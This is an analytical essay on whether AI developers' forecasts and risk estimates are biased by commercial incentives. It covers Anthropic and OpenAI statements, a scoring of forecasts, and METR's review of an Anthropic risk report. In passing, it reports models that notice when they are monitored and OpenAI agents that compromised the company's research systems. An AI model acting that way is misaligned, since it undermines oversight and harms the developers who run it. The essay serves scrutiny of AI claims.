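| 300 | 1.0%, or about 1 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or about 1 in 100,000 |

NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure in this way, and about 300 to support even the engineers' figure. Suppose an AI developer points to three years without a catastrophe. If each year counts as one trial, that record rules out only a yearly risk above 63%. The actual risk may be tiny, but the developer would need other evidence to show that.

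The 24 safe flights barely helped to choose between the two estimates either. Such a run was almost certain if the managers were right and had a 79% chance if the engineers were right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should afterwards have given the managers about a 56% chance of being right. The loss on the 25th flight then made the managers' figure almost impossible to defend.

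The calculation also assumes that every flight is equally dangerous. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in its booster joints. The previous flights provided little evidence about the risk of launching in such cold.

Hot gas had eroded the space shuttle's seals on several flights before the Challenger disaster. On one, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and NASA officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Near misses happen much more often than disasters, so they are far more useful for checking a risk estimate, provided the organisation doesn't count each one as a success.

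After Challenger, the Shuttle flew 87 times without a loss. That record alone was consistent with a loss rate of up to 3.4% per flight. Insulating foam often broke off the fuel tank during these launches, and because the Shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing.

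## Which way do AI developers' interests push their estimates?

When a bank is short of capital, it gains from underestimating the risk of its loans and has little to gain from overestimating it. An AI developer's position is more complicated because several audiences read the same estimate, and an error that helps the developer with one audience may hurt it with another.

The table shows which error would usually help a developer with each audience.

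| Estimate | Investors | Recruits | Customers | Regulators | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a new capability | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too late | Too late |
| Research speed-up | Too fast | Too fast | Little effect | Too slow | Too slow |
| Catastrophic risk | Too low for current models | Too high for people who join to reduce it | Too low | Too low to avoid rules, too high to burden rivals with them | Too high if shareholders sue, too low if victims do |
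| Strength of safeguards | Too strong | Too strong | Too strong, with false alarms too rare | Too strong | Too weak |
| Revenue | Too high before a share sale, too low after it | Too high | Too high | Too low | Too low |

People sue over broken promises, so developers can usually lower their legal risk by promising little. The legal incentives are mixed for catastrophic risk. Warning of a disaster weakens the case of shareholders who sue afterward, but it may strengthen the victims' case by suggesting that the company foresaw the harm. The incentives for revenue forecasts also depend on timing. A high forecast raises the price of shares that a company is about to sell, but once investors own the shares, executives would rather publish a forecast they can beat.

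Critics disagree most about catastrophic risk, and they make two opposite charges.

### Do developers play the danger down?

Delaying a new model is expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $180 million a day. A delay would cost the company only part of that, because some customers would move to a competitor. A developer avoids this cost if it judges its model to be just below a threshold.

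The evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that models behave unexpectedly and can notice when people are monitoring them, which makes their safety hard to assess. If an honest expert could call a risk anything from "very low" to "moderate", a company can choose the low end without anyone lying. A developer deciding whether it has crossed a threshold that would be expensive to cross faces much the same temptation as the German banks did.

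Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they carry on partly because of commercial pressure (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

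### Or do they advertise it?

The opposite charge is that developers exaggerate the danger because a dangerous product sounds powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly, explaining that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. That explanation could also make the model more attractive to organizations that want to find weaknesses in their own software, such as banks.

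Even talk of extinction needn't put investors off. An investor who plans to sell her shares in two years has little reason to worry about a disaster ten years away, and buying other shares wouldn't protect her from a disaster that killed everyone.

Warnings can also attract recruits. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The same article calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because naming the danger was part of the company's brand. Warnings may also hold back competitors if they lead to strict rules. Nolan reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" designed to slow its rivals. The company rejects the accusation.

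Many recent warnings concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

### A motive for every answer

If Anthropic rates a risk as low, critics can say it wants to avoid regulation, and if it rates the risk as high, they can say it is advertising. One of these explanations is available for any rating the company could publish, so neither gives readers much reason to think a particular rating is wrong. Critics can just as easily accuse people outside the companies who warn about AI of bias, since their jobs and status arguably depend on the risk being high. The same could be said of people who study nuclear war or climate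 change.

Incentives still matter, but anyone who claims an estimate is biased has to predict something that could turn out to be false. They could predict, for example, that estimates will differ when the incentives change but the facts stay the same. The German loans allowed such a test because some companies borrowed from two banks under different rules, but nobody has such clean data on AI developers.

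Both charges could also be true, because they may be about different estimates. A developer benefits if people believe that today's models are safe and that future ones will be enormously powerful. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's aims in line with people's intentions, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade, but that the risk from current models was low. His view is close to what a developer would want people to believe, but an honest person would also say this if the danger grows as models improve.

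### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

The closest thing to a test is to compare what one company told two audiences in the same year. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

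Favaro and Clark reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They argued that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and that, if it did, the occasional faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next "until we lose control of them". They also wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify.

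The call to slow down came just after Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion, and Nolan reported that some people wondered whether the company was stirring up excitement before the share sale. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not believe the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. If he is right about the chance, Anthropic could make the offer without having to slow down.

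But the essay also contains admissions that an advertisement would probably leave out. Favaro and Clark called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and Favaro and Clark warned that the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step in a research project than a human had. Its best model won 64% of the time in cases that the company had picked because the human had chosen poorly. Where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nolan and Scientific American both reported the eightfold increase without these caveats.

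Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, and readers disagreed about its tone. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called the risk factors in it the wildest in the history of share offerings. They ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Mowshowitz complained that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both may be right, because length is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes a danger, and even the risk factors of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words.

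The prospectus differs from the essay in how it treats both harm and self-improvement. In it, Ortutay reports, Anthropic warns that models might improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage the business. In June, self-improvement was a possibility that might justify a pause, but by Mowshowitz's account it was the core of the business plan in October, and Anthropic told investors that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

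Some of this difference arises because a prospectus has to describe threats to the shareholders' investment, so even the end of humanity appears in it as a financial risk. Anthropic was also open with investors about its mission, giving its purpose on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company's position on slowing down also stayed much the same, since in both documents it depends on the rest of the industry.

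Anthropic seems to have stressed the power of its models to everyone but described their danger more vividly to the public than to investors. Neither charge fits this record well by itself. If describing the danger helped sell shares, Anthropic would presumably have done so more vividly in the prospectus, and a company determined to hide the danger would not have published the essay. The difference in emphasis needn't mean that its estimates were biased, though in November Anthropic changed the prospectus's wording on how far AI was accelerating its research.

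### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares but was further from doing so. Both companies promoted new models at the start of September, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared what they told customers about safeguards. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

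The company closer to its share sale made the more attractive offer, as one might expect from the incentives. But two announcements are very little evidence, and Anthropic's filters may have improved. We can't tell from the 85% figure, because a filter would intervene less often if it mistook fewer harmless requests for dangerous ones, but also if it missed more dangerous ones. Customers may not care which happened, but a regulator should ask how many dangerous requests the new filter still catches.

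Like Anthropic, OpenAI has both warned about self-improvement and shown off its work on it. In December 2025 it described self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). It later published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* alongside an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that also discussed self-improvement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) joked that it was apparently "RSI day at OpenAI" and that the company no longer bothered to spell out the abbreviation, which stands for recursive self-improvement. Critics can call this hype, but people who were proud of their work and worried about where it was leading might behave the same way.

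### Who chooses to build AI

AI Impacts argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to join the field, so a company's estimates may be biased even if nobody there thinks about the audience.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a thousand equally well-informed people expect human-level AI in 30 years on average, and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. If only those who expect it within 20 years take jobs in the field, about 160 people join, and their average estimate is about 15 years. That is half the average for the whole group, although the people who joined know no more than the rest.

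AI Impacts thinks this bias matters only where forecasts rest on personal judgement rather than on an explicit procedure that guards against it. It also treats the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection.

Selection can inflate estimates of AI's dangers as well as its benefits. Someone who expects AI to be a modest convenience has little reason to build it or to spend a career making it safe. An AI company may therefore attract both people who overestimate AI's benefits and people who overestimate its dangers.

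Anthropic has measured how far its staff's expectations of AI differ from the public's. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The table also draws on a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
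| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
| Median growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model.

The question about a Nobel-level discovery gives the best comparison because both groups were forecasting the same event. The questions about work were about each person's own job, so a programmer and a nurse could give different answers and both be right.

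The staff may well know something that the public doesn't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, the AI agents employees were working with worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Some employees had also used Mythos before it was announced. Someone who has watched several generations of a model improve from inside the company has better evidence about the trend than someone who occasionally uses a chatbot.

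But the two groups roughly agreed about what AI could already do, so the staff's advantage can't simply be that they know current AI better. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve, which is the kind of disagreement selection would produce. Employees of a company that is about to sell shares also have a financial reason to hope they are right. Insiders and outsiders also differ well beyond Anthropic. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin about surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than the public, though their optimism was about whether AI would do good, not how soon it would be able to do particular things.

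The survey's method doesn't explain the gap. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers left out the 12% to 21% who answered "don't know", depending on the question. Counting them as "no" would have widened the gap on the Nobel question. When the polling firm asked a new sample in September, 44% expected such a discovery by 2030, so the public's view may have been moving towards the staff's.

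Anthropic could test more directly whether inside knowledge or selection explains the gap by surveying recruits before their first day and again a year later. If recruits gave the same answers as longtime employees before they started, inside knowledge would be a poor explanation.

### When a company admits something

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. If a developer would gain from calling its model safe but calls it dangerous, self-interest doesn't explain the statement, so the developer is more likely to believe it. But it is hard to know what an AI developer's interest is.

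Anthropic's interests may have pushed in both directions when it announced in November that it had met its automated-research threshold. Obligations followed, which gave the company a reason not to say so. But it was also telling prospective shareholders that progress was speeding up, and they may have welcomed the news.

The State of AI is only partly right to argue that the warnings in a prospectus deserve more attention than earlier talk of danger because managers make them under legal liability. Shareholders are much more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over a remote one it included, so a careful lawyer would write a long list whatever the managers believed. The prospectus is better evidence where it flatters the company, since liability makes exaggeration risky there.

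Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September, weeks before it filed to sell shares, and said that developers were "gambling with our lives". His leaving is good evidence that he meant it. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because he had joined for the company's safety reputation and probably took the danger seriously before he arrived. Hubinger stayed, so he sacrificed less by giving his warning. It might have hurt the share sale, but anyone who thinks that warnings of danger attract investors would expect it to help. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a set of mock risk factors, joked that employees might leave if the company stopped them from scaring everyone on social media.

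Admissions are easier to trust when they make a product look neither safe nor powerful. In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filters, which made the company look careless and did not make Claude look more capable. OpenAI made a similar but less embarrassing admission when it warned that Astra might interrupt legitimate work, an inconvenience that customers would have to pay for.

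## How have AI developers' forecasts of their own progress turned out?

We can't tell from developers' incentives whether their forecasts are wrong, but some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. The table lists ten fairly well-known ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and two of Anthropic's leaders. Each deadline is the latest date the wording allows.

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
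|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI aims to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | July 2027 | Open, but OpenAI broke up the team in 2024 |
| August 2023 | Amodei: in an hour's conversation, AI could seem "like a generally well educated human" in "two or three years" | August 2026 | Roughly met |
| March 2025 | Amodei: "we'll be there in three to six months", with AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed, then met at Anthropic about a year late |
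| March 2025 | Amodei: within a year, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not met by then |
| March 2025 | Amodei, on models that could help a novice make biological weapons: "We may actually hit that this year" | December 2025 | Roughly met in May 2025 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic expects powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| October 2025 | OpenAI aims for an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
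| October 2025 | OpenAI aims for a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 | March 2028, as OpenAI now puts it | Open |
| February 2026 | Amodei, on AI doing whole programming jobs: "I think we'll be there in one or two years" | February 2028 | Open |
| May 2026 | Clark: "more likely than not", and at least 60% likely, that an AI can build its own successor | December 2028 | Open |

### The 90% code forecast

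Amodei made the most famous of these forecasts on 10 March 2025, in an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked about jobs, he said that AI would soon write most code, though programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

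The most generous reading of Amodei's forecast is that he meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked that version in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using his public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams but more like 50% across the company. It counted merged code, meaning code added to the shared codebase. If single-use scripts are included, the share was probably closer to 90%.

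Anthropic has since published its own figures, most recently in the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November 2026, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
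| September 2026 | More than 90% | Anthropic's amended prospectus |

If the prospectus counts code roughly as the earlier figures did, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast, not within the three to six months he predicted. Redwood had guessed nine to 15 months, so even the sceptics may have been slightly too optimistic. The real date could be somewhat earlier, because Anthropic's May figure is conservative. Its records miss some of Claude's work, and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools, not from people.

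Amodei was slow to concede that his forecast had missed. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff pressed him, he said it was true "on many teams". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had "happened at Anthropic". The forecast had not come true by the company's own count of merged code, and Anthropic later explained that its leaders' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

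That is a legitimate way to count, but Amodei hadn't specified it in advance, and it was the one that made him right. This is better evidence of bias than the miss itself, because anyone can be off by a year about a new technology, while choosing the definition afterwards will nearly always help the forecaster. Redwood Research said it trusted precise statements in Anthropic's system cards much more than Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks.

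But Amodei said "the code", and most listeners probably took that to mean code in general. On that reading, the forecast failed badly. In the autumn of 2025, The Information put the question to Claude, which Amodei's company makes, and Claude gave him an F. It estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but a survey of 1,129 senior developers and 50 project managers supports the same conclusion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, about half of them said that AI helped with 10% to 50% of their code, and the average was 23.5%. These figures include a lot of code that people mostly wrote themselves.

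Amodei's prediction about AI writing "essentially all" code within a year is harder to judge, because he said only that this "may" happen. A forecast that something may happen can't really fail, so it deserves little credit or blame. Redwood Research pointed out that people often leave out the "may" when they quote him.

Still, dismissing the 90% forecast in March 2025 would have been a bigger mistake than believing it, at least about Anthropic. Claude's share of the company's code rose from a few percent to about half in eight months. Redwood Research tried to score its own skeptical forecast against Amodei's confident one and guessed that it had won by a little over one bit, meaning it had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability he had.

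The milestone was also, as Amodei told Patel, "a very weak criterion", because AI can write 90% of the lines while people still do most of the work of testing, planning and fixing. Europa Press reported that in the third quarter of 2026 the average Anthropic engineer added more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

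### Goals that a company marks itself

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the research-intern goal in a livestream in October 2025, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

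OpenAI published a fair amount of evidence that its researchers rely on AI. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Agents had also improved at the tasks researchers gave them. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A real intern also needs help, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. But the claim depends heavily on how "intern" is defined, and OpenAI set the goal, supplied the definition and took the measurements.

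A goal also differs from a forecast of the copper price because the company can work to meet it. If OpenAI hits its targets, that is evidence that it can plan its research, but weaker evidence that it can predict things it doesn't control.

Anthropic had even more control over the outcome of a recent forecast, because it decides when it has met its own threshold for AI-driven progress. On 2 November it told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" that threshold (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and eight days later it announced that it had. The result is therefore very little evidence of the company's skill at forecasting.

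Anthropic should find it harder to grade Clark's forecast generously. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described an AI that, when told to, could make a better version of itself "completely autonomously". In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Going from that to full autonomy in two years would be a large increase, though Claude's share of the code rose at least that fast.

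Even Clark's forecast may be hard to test. According to Europa Press, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. So Anthropic could have an AI like the one Clark described and never let it build a successor on its own. And if no such AI exists by the end of 2028, that alone won't show that the forecast was biased, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen 40% of the time.

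### Powerful AI by early 2027

In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as a person does, and work by itself for days or weeks.

Amodei was more cautious in his Council on Foreign Relations interview that month. He expected much the same kind of AI in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", which extends to March 2029, and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. Policymakers who read only the written version saw the earliest part of that range and no mention of his uncertainty.

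The deadline hasn't passed. AI has probably met the standard in mathematics, where it proved some of the field's most famous conjectures this autumn. It is much less clear whether it has in most other fields, and the definition requires all of these abilities in one system. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would not admit to being wrong, or would admit it late instead of revising the forecast during 2026. Redwood's own median estimate for when research engineering at the leading AI company would be fully automated was around the start of 2032.

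### OpenAI's plan to control superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team with Jan Leike. The company gave them four years and promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. In its announcement, OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and acknowledged that the team might fail.

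Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four years. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

OpenAI is still working on the problem, and its deadline is not until July 2027. But in July 2026 it discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it could not assume safety research would keep pace with more capable models. It would need to make remarkable progress in the next few months to meet the goal.

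This forecast was too optimistic, which suited a company that wanted regulators and recruits to think the danger was manageable. Sutskever and Leike probably believed it, since they staked several years of their careers on it. OpenAI reports that it met its deadline for a more capable AI, the research intern, but the team responsible for its main safety deadline lasted less than a year.

### How outsiders did

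People who don't work for AI developers have also made forecasts that can now be checked. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict what AI would be able to do a year later. It received 421 responses, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score. About half the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
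|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
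| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was about right twice, too low twice and too high once, with little sign of a bias towards fast progress. This is a good record for a year in which scores changed so much. Some of the forecasts look bolder than they were when compared with the starting levels, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the mathematics score to 24% and the software score to about 72% around the time people were answering.

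These people were outsiders only in that they weren't forecasting on a company's behalf. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The survey reached them mainly through X and a newsletter, so it probably selected for people interested in rapid progress. However, those who expected such machines before 2030 did no better or worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later.

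The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", but it did. Epoch AI thinks they were wrong mainly because they underestimated how much a model could help a novice. But some had also reasoned that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk. Many likewise expected developers to keep quiet about high scores on the cybersecurity test, and that forecast was also much too low. Correcting for the developers' incentives made their forecasts less accurate.

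In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. It paid them for accuracy and gave prizes for good arguments. Participants badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%.

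Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as an AI and a set of job-interview programming problems. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median answer of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from experts. The forecasters stopped updating their answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed, but when a later survey asked them directly about AGI, they gave only a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070.

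The Institute asked a new panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This time the milestone was AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than the previous panel's, but the two dates aren't directly comparable because the 2026 milestone is much harder to reach than the four tests.

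### After the mathematical results of autumn 2026

A few months after the panel answered, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In September OpenAI's agents settled a version, with an outside force, of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computing problems are hard even to solve approximately. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

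These results do not refute the panel. Its milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including managers, judges and therapists, and an AI that beats all mathematicians could still be a poor manager. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, which gives a model clear feedback while it learns. In February, Amodei told Patel he was almost certain that AI would master tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, but had slightly more doubt about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The autumn's proofs support the part of his forecast he was surest of, but are weaker evidence about the rest.

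But the results make 2047 and 2050 look late. The Institute's earlier panel gave AI very low odds of mastering a school contest, which it did within three years. Sixteen months after that, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who were that wrong about the easiest field for AI to learn might also be wrong about harder ones. The panel would probably give earlier dates if the Institute asked again today, though it isn't clear how much earlier.

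### Revenue

The clearest misses in revenue forecasts were too low, the opposite of what hype should produce. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected AI developers' revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Epoch AI calculated that even with a more up-to-date starting figure, their method would have given at most $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion.

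Anthropic's own projection for the second quarter of 2026 was also too low, by about 6% on the final figure that Rijo gives.

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years and guessed that growth would slow "somewhat" during 2026. That was a restrained guess for a chief executive preparing to sell shares. Revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure for a year earlier, so annual growth had not slowed. But it was only 47% higher than in the second quarter. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by less than five, so the slowdown may have begun in the summer.

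### How much bias does the record show?

Five of the ten deadlines in the first table have passed. Amodei's two forecasts about code gave dates that were too early, and the other three forecasts roughly came true. The two misses are effectively one, since he made both forecasts together and about the same trend. These results are too few to establish a bias. If there is one, developers seem to expect new capabilities about a year too soon and to grade their forecasts generously afterwards.

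Amodei has said since 2023 that one milestone or another was two or three years away, and some critics compare these forecasts to Musk's self-driving dates. But Amodei's milestones have changed, while Musk kept postponing the same one. In 2023 Amodei was talking about an AI that could hold an hour's conversation like an educated person, and in 2025 about one that could match Nobel Prize winners. The comparison will be much fairer if Anthropic reaches mid-2027 without powerful AI by its own definition and then announces that it is two years away.

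The outsiders' errors don't provide a clean baseline either. The Institute's 2022 panel predicted far slower progress in mathematics than occurred, while the AI Digest's forecasters, who shared many of the insiders' beliefs, were nearly right on most benchmarks. A reader in 2022 who dismissed the developers as biased and trusted the superforecasters instead would have been very surprised by the next four years.

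The larger problem is that people remember forecasts for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Suppose a hundred people at AI companies predict when AI will reach some milestone, and their predictions follow a bell curve centred on the correct date with a standard deviation of a year. If journalists quote only the ten earliest predictions, those will be about 21 months too early on average, even though the group has no bias. Forecasts of imminent upheaval make better headlines than forecasts of steady improvement, so the famous ones probably make developers' forecasts look more biased than they are.

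Developers choose their examples too. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within about five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Those predictions came true, but he chose which ones to mention. Critics still quote the code forecast he made in the same interview, but hardly anyone mentions that he also said Anthropic's models might reach the next level of danger that year. Two months later, the company put the stricter safeguards for that level on a new model because it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

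A fair test would need every forecast a developer made over some period, including the dull ones, with the definitions fixed beforehand. In 2025, Redwood Research asked Anthropic for something close to this, with clear predictions for the next three to 12 months about which programming tasks AI could do alone and how much it would speed up engineers. Redwood also worried that criticising Amodei's missed forecast would discourage executives from making forecasts that anyone could check.

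## How have AI developers' risk estimates fared under outside review?

Anyone could check Amodei's forecast about code because it had a deadline. A rating of "very low" risk is harder to check because it has no deadline, and a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for it. But an outside reviewer can check whether a company's evidence supports its rating. METR did this twice in 2026 for Anthropic's claims about AI automating research. Both times it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but disagreed with part of what Anthropic had told the public.

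### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It used AI research, the field it understood best, as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, the model was not close to automating more dangerous kinds of science.

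Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because Claude already scored near the top of most standard tests. The crucial question was whether the model could do this within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely. Anthropic messaged the other five to ask what they had meant, then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

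METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR said an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

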